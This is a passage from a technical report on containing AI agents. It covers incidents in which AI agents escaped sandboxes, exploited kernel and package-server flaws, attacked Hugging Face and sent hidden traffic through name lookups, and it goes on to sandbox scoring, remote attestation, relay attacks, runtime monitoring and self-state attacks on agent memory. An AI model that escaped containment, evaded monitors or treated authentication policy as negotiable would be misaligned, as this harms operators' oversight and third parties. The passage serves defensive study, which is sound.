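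OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the run was safe, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. Monitoring raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Even if the 30-minute rule did not cover this alert, the delay shows that shutdown can fail even when detection works.

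OpenAI has since added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the access, and now permits lookups only from a limited list. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models until it had validated the fix and tested the system further.

### Causes of the failures

| Cause | Where it contributed | What would have addressed it |
|---|---|---|
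| Misconfiguration | Live internet in Anthropic's evaluations; OpenAI's open name-lookup server | Testing every route out before a run |
| Unpatched software | A publicly known kernel flaw on an OpenAI machine, which agents exploited on 19 July | Faster updates |
| Shared service | Artifactory, which connected OpenAI's sandboxes to each other and to the internet | A separate package store for each agent, without internet access |
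| Excess credentials | One Artifactory credential for many agents; cloud, database and code credentials within reach of Hugging Face's workers | Narrow credentials outside the sandbox |
| Slow response | Nearly eight weeks between OpenAI's first observations and the shutdown; about three months at Anthropic | Automatic shutdown, and staff with clear authority to stop a run |

Updates would have helped with only some of these. Nobody outside the runs knew about the Artifactory flaws that the agents used, so there was no patch to install. Known flaws can also remain on a fully updated machine. Trail of Bits found that Debian 12, an older but still supported Linux release, lacked some fixes that the software's developers had already published.

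A slow response was probably the main reason a leak became a major incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents the technical report as an account of several missed warnings. If staff had stopped the evaluations on 27 June and kept them stopped, they would have acted two weeks before the first command ran at Hugging Face. The delay also affected the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI trained it while the message board and the route to the internet were open, and found that training had reinforced unauthorised communication. A model trained in a sandbox with an unrepaired hole can therefore learn to look for others.

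### Damage that other layers prevented

Some barriers did work. On 9 July, an agent escaped its container and took full control of the virtual machine around it. It then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. A network boundary that does not depend on the container is meant to stop an agent that has escaped it. The block delayed the agent only briefly before it found a way through Artifactory.

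At Hugging Face, one GPT-5.6 agent obtained a machine's temporary credentials, which let it read information about that machine and its own workload. The cluster refused its requests for secrets and for wider listings. Other agents used different credentials to obtain secrets, so this limit did not contain the whole group.

Agents also took over a customer's container at Modal, a cloud company. Modal says the agents did not compromise its platform or the isolation between customers. But the container had network access, and the agents attacked Hugging Face from it. The egress controls described earlier therefore matter even when no agent escapes its container.

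In Anthropic's case, PyPI's security system removed the malicious package after about an hour. Anthropic ran the evaluations on infrastructure with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data. This separation limited the potential damage, but Claude was attacking outside systems, so its actions did not test the separation.

Other good outcomes are harder to attribute to a barrier. OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted container image in Artifactory with their own, and OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the replacement. OpenAI does not identify a control that stopped workloads from running it, so this may have been luck. It also does not explain which boundary kept the agents away from customer data.

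### Would a better sandbox have held?

In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments for programmers and agents, argues that many sandboxes are badly built and that the Hugging Face incident "would have unfolded very differently" with a properly configured one. The only permitted exit from OpenAI's sandbox was a proxy, which he considers a much weaker barrier than one enforced below the application level.

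OpenAI's repairs give this view some support, because microVMs, a second network barrier and a research environment without Artifactory were all possible before July. Including the shared server with internet access that agents exploited was a design choice.

Trail of Bits takes the opposite view of ordinary virtual machines, saying they have too much attack surface (software that an attacker can interact with). Before the last escape, the tester had rebuilt the virtual machine software from its latest source with only the features he needed, but the model still found several previously unknown flaws. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier endorses the firm's conclusion, writing "It won't work", but adds no evidence of his own. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that expert assessments and cyber benchmarks had already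 pointed to models with this level of ability.

The test is less clear-cut than the firm's title suggests. The first of the three "escapes" crashed the host before the model had read the protected file, though the tester has no doubt that it would have succeeded with more work. The same model also crashed the host when it attacked Firecracker, the microVM monitor with few emulated devices, but it did not escape. The tester thinks it might have done so with more time. The failure supports choosing a boundary with less code to attack, though one attempt cannot prove that Firecracker is safe.

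The rebuild of Artifactory is stronger evidence for the pessimists. OpenAI's engineers knew that agents had abused the server. They closed the known holes and restricted what agents could request, but agents got through again within about a day of the evaluations restarting. Fixing known faults was not enough while many persistent agents could still reach a large, complicated service.

Both sides want fewer exposed components and disagree mainly about how far that can go. A sandbox with no network and no shared services might well have held in July, but an agent that installs packages, does research and debugs software needs some connections, and each one adds code that may contain a flaw. It is still unclear how useful an agent would remain in a sandbox small enough to trust.

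In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Matthew Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, assesses other people's arguments in the dispute. He criticises OpenAI for ignoring the message board in May and for rebuilding the server in July without patching a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. Better maintenance and supervision of the sandbox could have avoided these failures. But Green also warns that the known incidents may be "just the tip of the iceberg", because outside investigators keep finding traces of agents on public websites, and agents were still escaping in September.

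Most participants in this debate have something to sell or defend. Coder benefits if customers believe that the right product solves the problem. Trail of Bits sells security work and received early access to the model from OpenAI. OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". That description suits OpenAI, as the company responsible, but its own timeline shows weeks of similar behaviour beforehand.

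OpenAI and Trail of Bits give overlapping practical advice. OpenAI calls for several independent controls for each security goal, and Trail of Bits recommends minimal access, active monitoring, time limits and a fresh environment for each use. Some researchers also try to contain the next flaw by separating components further, as Airlock does with its sandbox and supervisor.

### Scoring a sandbox

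Coder's chief executive wants a testable definition of a good sandbox. He thinks the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a scoring scheme published in March 2026 that divides containment into seven layers, provides most of one. He tried to assess OpenAI's sandbox from the company's public statements but could fill in only part of the scoring table.

| Layer | What it covers | His score for OpenAI's sandbox |
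|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | Separation of the agent from the host | Unknown |
| 2. Resource limits | Use of processor, memory, disk and time | Unknown |
| 3. Filesystem boundary | Files the agent can read, write or delete | Unknown |
| 4. Network boundary | Systems the agent can contact | 2 |
| 5. Credentials and secrets | Credentials the agent can see, use or steal | 0 or 1 |
| 6. Action governance | Limits on destructive or unauthorised actions | 0 or 1, by design |
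| 7. Observability and audit | Records of what the agent did, when and why | Partial |

The strength of each layer gets a score from 0 to 4:

- **0:** Nothing enforces the rule.
- **1:** The rule depends on cooperation, as with a proxy setting that a program can ignore.
- **2:** Software enforces the rule and the agent cannot bypass it from inside, but an operator could change it.
- **3:** The kernel enforces the rule and it cannot be lifted once applied, as with Landlock and seccomp.
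- **4:** The protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox, as when a microVM has no network device.

A second score, from 0 to 3, rates how finely each layer can be controlled. The taxonomy also sets minimum scores for particular threats. Data theft, for example, counts as addressed only if the filesystem, network and credential layers each score at least 2. Users who combine several products take the highest score at each layer.

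The project has scored 26 products, but nearly all the scores come from documentation rather than hands-on tests. It includes a program that can check a real sandbox.

Even a verified score describes the type of barrier, not the quality of its code. By the scale's description, an ordinary virtual machine seems to earn the same 4 for compute isolation as Firecracker, because the host's files are absent from both, yet GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from only one of them. A network proxy can likewise earn the 2 that the data-theft rule requires and still contain an unknown flaw, as Artifactory did. Taking the highest score at each layer assumes that the combined products do not weaken one another, which may be false if they share a kernel, a credential or a package server.

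Coder's chief executive points out two further gaps. The taxonomy has no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as an emergency shutdown or the automatic replacement of stolen credentials. The seventh layer rates whether logs exist and are intact, but not how quickly a warning reaches someone who can act on it. OpenAI's alert of 27 June did reach responders, who traced it to the right evaluation and let the evaluation continue.

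## Proving what software a machine started and which machine it is

A sandbox's score is useful only if the provider's machine runs the software that was scored. Tests run inside the sandbox cannot confirm this if the host is dishonest. Suppose the web shop in the earlier example moves its bug-fixing agent to a rented server. The shop wants to hand over its GitHub token only if the server started the firmware, kernel and agent image that the shop approved. To check this, it needs a startup record that software on the server cannot rewrite.

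### Measured boot

Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with its own keys and registers. During start-up, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it and passes the hash to the TPM, which mixes it into a register. Engineers call this measured boot. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, the documentation of a widely used open-source firmware project, gives the rule:

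new = H(old || H(component))

H is the hash function, and || joins two strings end to end. Software can change the register only by adding another hash by this rule, so it cannot write a value of its choice. The registers used during start-up return to their initial values only when the machine restarts.

With one register that starts at zero, the rented server goes through three steps:

1. A small piece of fixed code hashes the firmware: R₁ = H(0 || H(firmware)).
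2. The firmware hashes the kernel: R₂ = H(R₁ || H(kernel)).
3. The kernel hashes the agent image: R₃ = H(R₂ || H(agent image)).

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this simplified example gives each component a number below 97 instead. Each update multiplies the register's old value by 10, adds the component's number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97.

| What the server starts, in order | After step 1 | After step 2 | Final value |
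|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware (12), kernel (45), agent image (30) | 12 | 68 | 31 |
| Firmware (12), altered kernel (46), agent image (30) | 12 | 69 | 41 |
| Firmware (12), agent image (30), kernel (45) | 12 | 53 | 90 |

Changing one component changes the final value, and so does loading the same components in a different order. But an attacker could easily cheat the toy rule by loading the altered kernel and then choosing an agent image with the number 20, which brings the register back to 31. A sound hash function prevents this in practice.

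An altered kernel could report a false hash for the agent image, but it cannot remove its own hash, which the firmware recorded before the kernel ran. The same is true of each earlier stage, back to the fixed code that runs first, which nothing measures. Security engineers call this code a root of trust, and someone, usually the manufacturer, has to vouch for it.

A typical TPM has 24 registers. Firmware uses registers 0 to 7, mostly even numbers for code and odd ones for configuration, and the operating system uses 8 to 15. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* shows a log of 136 measurements from one start-up of a computer running Ubuntu Linux. The TPM keeps only the resulting register values, so the computer stores the log separately. Anyone checking the machine can recompute the register values from the log, and if somebody has edited it, they will not match those in the TPM.

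Firmware must leave anything that varies between start-ups, such as the clock or the fan speed, out of its measurements, because including it would make the right value impossible to predict. *Measured Boot*, from the coreboot firmware project, describes a separate register for changing data for the same reason. TianoCore also excludes serial numbers, so two identical computers that start the same software should end up with the same register values, which identify the software but not the machine.

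Measured boot does not block anything. A server with a malicious kernel starts normally, and the record helps only if someone examines it.

### Remote attestation step by step

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has published a common vocabulary for this examination in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The document distinguishes three main roles. The attester, here the rented server, produces evidence about itself. The verifier judges that evidence. The relying party, here the company's token service, acts on the verdict.

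1. The verifier sends the server a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
2. The TPM signs the nonce and its register values with an attestation key, which is meant never to leave the chip. The server returns the signed values with the log.
3. The verifier checks the signature. It also checks an endorsement of the key, typically a certificate in which the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
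4. It checks that the nonce is the one it sent. An old answer that someone recorded and replayed contains a different nonce.
5. It compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes of software it accepts.
6. It sends a signed result to the token service, which decides under its own rules whether to release the token.

The company can supply the reference value for an agent image it builds itself, but firmware values usually have to come from the manufacturer. The token service may also refuse a server that passed the check, for example because the company has approved it for public code but not for customer data.

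The nonce proves that the TPM signed its response after the verifier sent its request, but the measurements in that response may be much older. If a server started three months ago, its TPM produces a new signature over measurements taken then, which do not cover changes made to the software after it loaded.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two alternatives to nonces. The attester can add a signed timestamp to its evidence, but this requires a trustworthy clock, which many TEEs lack. Alternatively, a central service can regularly send everyone a new shared identifier, which the attester includes in its evidence. Verifiers then don't have to remember a separate nonce for each machine, but they may accept any evidence from the same period.

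### Passports and background checks

The evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier and receives a signed result, which it can show to several relying parties. In the background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which passes it to the verifier to check.

Cohere's *Remote Attestation* documents a service that uses both. Cohere, a developer of language models, runs models for customers in confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs. A proxy on the customer's side sends no data until the attestation check succeeds.

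On machines with AMD processors, Cohere uses the background-check model. The proxy sends a nonce, receives the raw evidence and checks the processor's part itself, so it acts as both verifier and relying party. For the GPU, it relies on an NVIDIA service to compare the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. On machines with Intel processors, Cohere uses the passport model. The confidential VM sends its evidence to Intel Trust Authority, a service run by Intel, and receives a signed token valid for a few minutes. The proxy checks Intel's signature and the policy Intel applied.

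With the AMD route, the customer gets a response to its own nonce and has fewer outside parties to trust. With the Intel route, the proxy never has to interpret raw evidence, but it may accept a result that is a few minutes old. Intel also both makes the processor and judges the evidence. It offers proof that its verification service runs unmodified code, but that proof relies on Intel's hardware too.

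*Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026), an IETF draft, recommends that future protocols support both the passport and background-check models. Passports are faster and still work when the verifier is offline. Background checks give fresher results, but an outside verifier learns which machines the relying party contacts and when.

Cohere publishes the reference values as signed releases in a public repository. It says the source code is open and that anyone can rebuild the software and compare the hashes. This is much better than an unexplained list of hashes, provided someone independent does the rebuilding. The customer also has to trust the proxy, which is Cohere's own program and decides whether the check has succeeded.

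### Releasing a secret after the check

An attestation result has most force when something valuable depends on it. The company can build its agent image without any secrets and supply them only after a successful check:

1. The server starts the image. Software in it generates a key pair and keeps the private key in memory.
2. The server includes a hash of the public key in its signed evidence.
3. The verifier approves the evidence, including this hash.
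4. The token service encrypts the GitHub token with the public key and sends it to the server.

Only software with the private key can decrypt the token. If the server's operator starts a modified image, the measurements don't match and the token service sends nothing. Birkholz and colleagues give a similar example in which a manufacturer ships an encrypted AI model and releases the decryption key to devices that pass the check.

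The check protects the secret only until the company releases it. An attacker who takes over the server an hour later may find the token in memory. The company can revoke a token or let it expire, but it cannot take back a decryption key that someone has copied. Attestation doesn't stop prompt injection either, so the company should release the token to a proxy outside the agent's sandbox, as in the earlier designs, rather than to the agent.

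Mihalcea also proposes asking for new evidence over the existing connection before a particularly consequential action, such as a payment. This evidence should cover settings that affect the agent's behaviour, including its permissions and enabled capabilities. The draft presents this as a requirement for future protocols and does not specify how to meet it.

### Relayed evidence

Suppose an attacker runs a server, and the company connects to it by mistake. The company sends a nonce. The attacker forwards it to a legitimate server running the approved image, receives signed evidence and presents this as his own. The nonce is fresh, the signature is genuine and the measurements match. If the company then sends its token over the same connection, the attacker receives it.

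*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) already described this relay attack, in which a compromised endpoint claims properties that belong to a third system. In *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), Gu, Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker can also forward the victim's requests to the honest service, so the victim gets correct answers while the attacker reads everything.

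Engineers prevent relays by tying the evidence to the encrypted connection, a technique called channel binding. Most such connections use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure websites. The 2018 design embeds the binding information in the server's TLS certificate. An attacker can still forward evidence that identifies the honest server's public key, but he cannot complete the connection without the matching private key. Cohere takes a related approach and encrypts each request with a public key identified in the evidence, so a machine that relays the request cannot read it.

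Binding evidence to a key fails if the private key leaks. *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the United States' National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes this weakness in Cocos AI, which runs AI workloads in confidential VMs. An attacker who extracts the server's temporary TLS key can impersonate the attested service. The flaw affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on AMD and Intel hardware, and no patch existed when NVD published the entry in March 2026.

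The researchers who found the flaw used ProVerif, a program that analyses security protocols mathematically. Cocos AI's own advisory rated the severity at 7.8 out of 10, according to *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, from the IETF TLS mailing list. The attacker first has to get the key out of protected memory, for instance through physical access or a side channel, and anyone who can do that may be able to steal other secrets. Because the binding is missing, the attacker can also use the stolen key to divert clients.

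The researchers recommend tying evidence to a value that both ends of a connection derive from that connection's secrets, using a TLS function called an exporter. The honest server's connection to the attacker yields a different value from the attacker's connection to the company, so the company rejects the forwarded evidence. This works only if the measured software calculates the value itself rather than signing one that someone else supplies. In slides for a July meeting, Sardar (2026), one of the researchers, listed three IETF drafts with the same weakness, so the standards are still unsettled.

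Attestation is also difficult to add to existing services. *A Holistic Approach for Trustworthy Distributed Systems with WebAssembly and TEEs* (2023) warns that adding it to a connection's opening exchange can slow the exchange down and tie a system to one kind of TEE. Gu and colleagues built TLSLatch to add attestation without changing applications or their TLS software. It attests that the server's temporary contribution to the connection key comes from inside the confidential VM, and holds back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds.

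### Where does the agent run?

Channel binding shows that the company is talking to the machine that produced the evidence. The company needs separate evidence for each of three other facts: which machine it is, who owns it and what country it is in.

#### Which machine

The attestation key identifies the machine because the manufacturer certifies each key for one chip. A verifier that accepts every genuine chip will accept a genuine computer in the attacker's home. Birkholz and colleagues therefore suggest that an organisation can list the keys of its own machines or, if it has many, issue its own endorsements for them.

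*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a tool for checking that a machine is one the organisation has certified. The organisation reads each processor's unique identifier from evidence signed or certified by the manufacturer, then signs a certificate for that identifier. A verifier performs the normal attestation and also checks that the identifier in the evidence matches the one in the certificate. The organisation can revoke the certificate if it sells the machine or suspects an attack.

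Sakurai aims to make physical attacks harder. An attacker can easily tamper with the memory of a machine on his own desk, but would have to get into a guarded data centre to reach one there. In tests on Intel machines rented from Google and Microsoft, the extra check added about 5 milliseconds. The tool also supports AMD and Arm processors, although Sakurai had to emulate the Arm hardware.

AMD and Intel have narrower equivalents, each of which works only with its maker's processors. AMD certifies a signing key for registered cloud providers, and Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let a machine's owner sign for its identifier. TEE Anchor covers more hardware, but it too relies on the organisation to register the right machines and guard them properly. Its threat model excludes insiders who physically tamper with the machines.

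#### Which account and which workload

A cloud customer often cares more about which account controls a machine than about which machine it is. SPIFFE is a standard for giving running programs a cryptographic identity, and SPIRE is the software that usually implements it.

SPIRE works in two stages. In the first, node attestation, a SPIRE program on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is on. In a cloud, the proof can be a document, signed by the provider, that names the virtual machine, the account and the region. In the second stage, SPIRE identifies the individual program that is asking for an identity. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists the properties SPIRE can check, including the program's user account, Kubernetes service account and container image hash. If these match a registered entry, the program receives a short-lived certificate or token,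 which it can exchange for other secrets at a store such as HashiCorp's Vault.

The company could therefore release its GitHub token only to a container with the approved image in its own cloud account. This is easier to set up than a full check of the firmware and kernel, and it prevents an ordinary program on the same machine from claiming the agent's identity. But SPIRE gets the program's properties from the machine's own kernel and container software, so an attacker who controls the kernel can supply false ones unless node attestation also includes measurements that reveal the changes. Otsuka and colleagues add that SPIFFE authenticates the container and not its content, so it gives no assurance about what the agent will do next.

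#### Which place

Neither a chip's key nor a cloud account is tied to a fixed location. Sakurai treats where a machine resides as a question of which organisation manages it, but a large cloud provider has data centres in many countries. A cloud provider's signed document includes the machine's region, but this is the provider's own statement, so it is no use to someone who suspects the provider of moving the machine.

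Other common signs of location are easier to falsify. An IP address shows where part of a network is registered, but a distant machine can route its traffic through that network. A satellite receiver may get no signal inside a data centre. If it does, the host's software can alter the reading before it enters the evidence, and an attacker with a transmitter can fake the satellites' signals.

Response times give firmer evidence, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a testing station sends a nonce and gets a correctly signed answer after *t* milliseconds, the key that signed it is at most 150*t* kilometres away, so an answer within 4 milliseconds means the key is within 600 kilometres. A machine can make itself appear farther away by delaying its answer, but not closer.

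This limit is often too loose to be useful. A circle of 600 kilometres around Frankfurt includes Paris, Prague and Zurich, so it doesn't establish the country. Signing time loosens the limit further. Sakurai cites about 550 milliseconds for attestation by a separate TPM chip and 300 for a virtual one. At 300 milliseconds, the limit is 45,000 kilometres, more than twice the greatest distance between two places on Earth. The tester could subtract the usual signing time, but an error of 10 milliseconds shifts the result by 1,500 kilometres. A workable test therefore needs a key that signs faster, which the attestation certifies. The test also works only if nobody has copied that key to a machine nearer the station.

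### Why agents strain reference values

Reference values suit software that changes rarely and in known ways. Mihalcea notes that an agent's model, enabled tools and prompt template can change without any change to its program, and that they usually change more often than the platform it runs on.

Suppose the company accepts 3 versions of the firmware, 4 kernels and 10 versions of the agent image, and lets users switch 8 plugins on or off. If the server adds the hash of each component it loads to one register in a fixed order, that register has 3 × 4 × 10 × 2⁸ = 30,720 acceptable final values. With the log, the verifier can check each component separately against a list of 25 hashes. The company still has to add the hash of every update to that list before the first server installs it, or the check will reject a healthy machine.

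The verifier can't use the log to check content that nobody can know in advance. An agent may download a package halfway through a task, receive a new tool description from an outside server, read a bug report from a stranger or add a note to its memory. The server running the agent can hash all of this, but the verifier has no correct hashes to compare them with.

The evidence also covers only the machines that produce it. If the rented server sends its prompts to a model provider, the server's TPM contains no measurement of the model or the provider's system message. The company would need separate evidence from the provider and from every outside tool server.

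In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) suggest, as a speculative idea, fixing an agent's complete set of tools when it starts and including that set in the measurement. A service that receives the agent's requests could then check which tools the agent has. This would rule out agents that fetch new tools as they work, and the permitted tools could still be dangerous in combination.

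The check also has to run outside the model. Kurtz and Krawiecka report an experiment in which two agents were instructed to authenticate each other but, in one run, agreed to skip the check in one direction. The experimenters concluded that the models had treated the policy as negotiable. If a conventional program enforces the check by refusing the connection, the agents cannot persuade it to make an exception.

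A perfect match identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. A verifier whose list still included the unpatched kernel that OpenAI's agents exploited in July would have approved a machine running it. Someone has to remove such versions from the list when a flaw becomes known and examine new ones before adding them. Kurtz and Krawiecka note that the assurance is only as good as that examination.

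A thorough examination can cover much of the behaviour of a program that always does the same thing with the same input. An agent's behaviour also depends on what the model generates and on text that arrives after start-up, such as the hostile product review in the first section, and no examination beforehand can cover all of that.

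## Checking that the runtime has not changed since start-up

At 9:00, the web shop's rented server passes the attestation check and receives the GitHub token. A minute later, an attacker exploits a flaw and loads their own module into the kernel. New evidence at 9:05 would not reveal the module, because the TPM still holds the start-up measurements. The same gap between check and use exists when Sandlock pauses a system call, but it lasts microseconds there and can last months on a server.

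Software can change immediately after a check, so no check can guarantee that the runtime is still unchanged. Engineers reduce this risk by continuing to check the machine while it runs.

### Files, kernel memory and behaviour

The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), part of the Linux kernel, extends measured boot to files that the machine loads later. Before the kernel runs a program or loads a library or module, IMA hashes the file and adds the hash to a log. If the machine has a TPM, IMA normally also mixes the hash into one of the TPM's registers, so an attacker who takes over the kernel afterwards cannot remove earlier entries without being detected. A verifier compares the log with a list of approved hashes.

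IMA measures a program's file, not the running program, so the hash stays the same if an attacker alters the program's code in memory. IMA may also fail to measure a Python script that an agent writes and runs, because the kernel starts the Python interpreter, which is on the approved list. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends monitoring the behaviour of AI software written in interpreted languages such as Python.

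Kernel-memory checks examine structures that attackers often alter. One is the system-call table, which lists the kernel function that handles each type of request from a program. An attacker who replaces the entry for opening files can control what every program sees when it opens a file. A checker hashes the table at start-up and again at intervals, then compares the results. It can also compare the loaded kernel modules with an allowlist. A simple hash doesn't work for structures that change constantly, such as the list of running processes, so more advanced tools check whether these structures are still consistent with one another.

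Behavioural monitoring usually relies on eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. These programs record new processes, network connections and patterns of system calls, and a monitor compares these records with a list or a learned profile.

| Check | What it reads | When | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMA | Files such as programs, libraries and kernel modules | When the kernel loads them | Changes in memory, and many scripts |
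| Kernel-memory check | System-call table, interrupt table, module list and, in advanced tools, other structures | At intervals | Hooks attached through the kernel's tracing features, unless the tool lists them, and changes undone between checks |
| Behavioural monitoring | New processes, connections and system calls | As events occur, with regular reports | Attacks that stay within the normal profile, and data hidden in permitted connections |

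In OpenAI's September incident, an agent reached a chatbot through name lookups, which are traffic of the last kind. A monitor might detect this only if it ran the optional check of looked-up names.

### MITRE's framework

Spina and several of her co-authors work at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, and the others at two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary. Their framework, a draft for public comment from May 2026, combines these checks for software that runs in TEEs. It sorts the evidence into three layers:

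- Platform state covers the hardware and firmware. The evidence includes a report signed by the processor, start-up measurements, minimum firmware versions and confirmation that debugging is off. Each GPU that runs as a TEE needs its own report.
- Image state covers the software that the operator meant to load. The evidence includes hashes and signatures of container images, IMA's start-up log and a signed list of each image's components.
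- Runtime state covers what happens afterwards, through kernel-memory checks, new IMA entries and behavioural monitoring. The default interval between checks is 60 seconds.

An appraiser compares the evidence with reference values and gives each layer a verdict. A fixed matrix turns these into one result:

| Verdicts | Overall result | Action |
|---|---|---|
| All active layers pass | Pass | Keep trusting the machine |
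| Application behaviour raises an alert, the rest pass | Alert | Keep trusting it, and notify the relying party |
| Platform, a required GPU or image fails | Fail | Withdraw trust immediately |
| Kernel check fails | Fail | Withdraw trust |
| Application behaviour fails | Fail | Withdraw trust |

The alert level lets operators run behavioural monitoring in a learning mode before enforcing it. "Withdraw trust" can mean blocking the machine's traffic or cutting off its access to keys. An identity system such as SPIRE can also stop renewing the credentials of a machine that no longer passes the check.

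An attacker might stop the reports to hide a failure, so the framework treats a machine as having failed if no evidence arrives for two intervals, or 120 seconds by default. Each report carries a higher number than the last so that nobody can replay an old one. An attacker who strikes just after a check still has about a minute before the next, which is plenty of time to copy a token. Regular checks therefore do more to limit how long he can stay than what he can steal at first. The framework recommends letting a relying party request an extra check at any time, which the shop could do before a consequential action.

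Spina and colleagues place the appraiser inside the TEE or next to it. The raw evidence can amount to gigabytes of kernel memory and may reveal private details, so the appraiser releases only the signed verdict. Outsiders therefore cannot judge the evidence for themselves. The framework allows the appraiser to run in a container beside the agent, where an attacker who controls the shared kernel may be able to falsify the verdict, or at a higher privilege level, where the attacker would have to break another barrier first.

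The operator could also be dishonest, or an attacker could have stolen the operator's login. In the framework, the platform's vendor therefore sets the reference values for the kernel and the monitoring software, and the customer cannot override them.

#### Controls for AI workloads

A model's weights can exceed 100 GB, so hashing them at every start would take too long. The framework has the operator store them with authenticated encryption, which reveals any alteration when the weights are decrypted. The model's publisher signs a list of the model's files. A second signed list names the databases and document collections that the model may consult, and behavioural monitoring reports connections to any others.

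IMA also measures the files that contain system prompts, filter rules and safety policies. The framework recommends keeping these in separate files, because rules written into the application's source code are covered only by the hash of the whole container image.

For changes in the model's output, the framework provides only a place to connect outside monitoring tools, and leaves the format of their evidence to a later version. It treats many prompt injections and poisoned training data as problems that infrastructure attestation cannot address.

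### Data that the agent may lawfully change

A fixed hash cannot verify an agent's memory file, because the agent is supposed to add to it. The same can be true of its skills, schedules and list of registered tools, so the agent's behaviour can change while its program and model still match their start-up measurements.

In *Ring-0 by Default*, which compares coding agents with operating systems, Li and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Text that each agent wrote to a memory file was included in the model's input at the next session. Deleting the file left a copy of the text in the session transcript. With approval checks switched off, all three agents could also edit their own settings file, but the researchers did not test whether the programs then used the new settings.

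Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, call the memory, instructions and configuration that govern an agent's later behaviour its self-state. In a self-state attack, a compromised agent corrupts this data with permissions it already has. Suppose the web-shop agent adds one of two lines to its memory file:

- "Pass the payment tests before proposing a change."
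- "Skip the payment tests before proposing a change."

The two lines have the same length. The operating system sees the same program, under the same account, add the same number of bytes to the same file. Chen and colleagues write π(x) for the information about an operation x that a defence receives. If a malicious write a and a legitimate write ℓ give it identical information, then

π(a) = π(ℓ), so D(π(a)) = D(π(ℓ))

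for any decision rule D that uses only this information and treats equal inputs equally. The rule has to allow both writes or block both. This does not apply to a defence that reads the text or knows what task the agent is doing, and not every self-state attack resembles a legitimate write so closely.

#### Tests of existing defences

Chen and colleagues built a simplified version of OpenClaw and ran it on Linux with four kinds of work: coding, research, system operations and general assistance. They collected 55 attack runs. In 35 of them, hostile text led the model to make a lasting change. In the other 20, the researchers made the change directly, using the agent's account, because they were studying what happens after a takeover. They compared these with 60 normal runs, 32 of which included a legitimate change to self-state.

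They first tried to protect the agent's long-term memory file against six kinds of change. Making the file read-only blocked ordinary edits, but the agent could still replace or delete it, even when the administrator owned it. Three stronger measures (a flag that makes a file unchangeable, and the Linux access-control systems Landlock and AppArmor) blocked all six kinds of change, but also blocked an update that the operator had approved.

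Detection involved a similar trade-off:

| Detector | What it uses | Attack runs detected | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Files before and after the run | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | System events and fixed rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | A graph of processes and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| Statistical model for each kind of work | Size and timing of writes | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
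| Decision tree | Writes and related activity | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

Totals are smaller where a detector could judge only some of the runs. Among normal runs, AIDE flagged exactly the 32 that changed self-state, so it detected change rather than malice. The decision tree raised the fewest false alarms but caught only 15 of all 55 attacks (27%). If one session in 1,000 were an attack and these rates held, the decision tree would raise about 50 false alarms per 1,000 sessions and catch one attack roughly every 3,700 sessions.

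Backups worked better. Copies stored under a separate account survived an attack that tried to destroy them, while copies under the agent's own account did not. In a further test, backups restored the data after all eight attacks. But restoring a backup also discards legitimate changes made since it was taken, and somebody has to know which copy predates the attack.

The exact rates are uncertain because the 60 normal runs repeat only 20 scenarios and the four kinds of work are not a representative sample. The argument about identical information does not depend on these rates. Chen and colleagues suggest giving updates a separate path, such as a trusted program that receives the agent's proposed notes and decides whether to save them. They have not tested this, and the program would still need a way to recognise a harmful note.

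### Linking evidence to what the agent does

Two recent systems attest something closer to the agent's behavior than a hash of its program. One lets a user check a claim by an agent's developer, and the other lets the operator of a computing cluster monitor agents that may have been hijacked.

#### Proof-of-Guardrail

A developer may claim that a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's inputs and outputs, screens every reply. Users cannot verify this on a remote service, and the developer may not want to reveal the agent's private prompts. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use a TEE to prove the claim without revealing the agent:

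1. The developer loads an open-source guardrail and a wrapper program into the TEE, which measures both.
2. The developer then loads the private agent, which the measurement does not cover.
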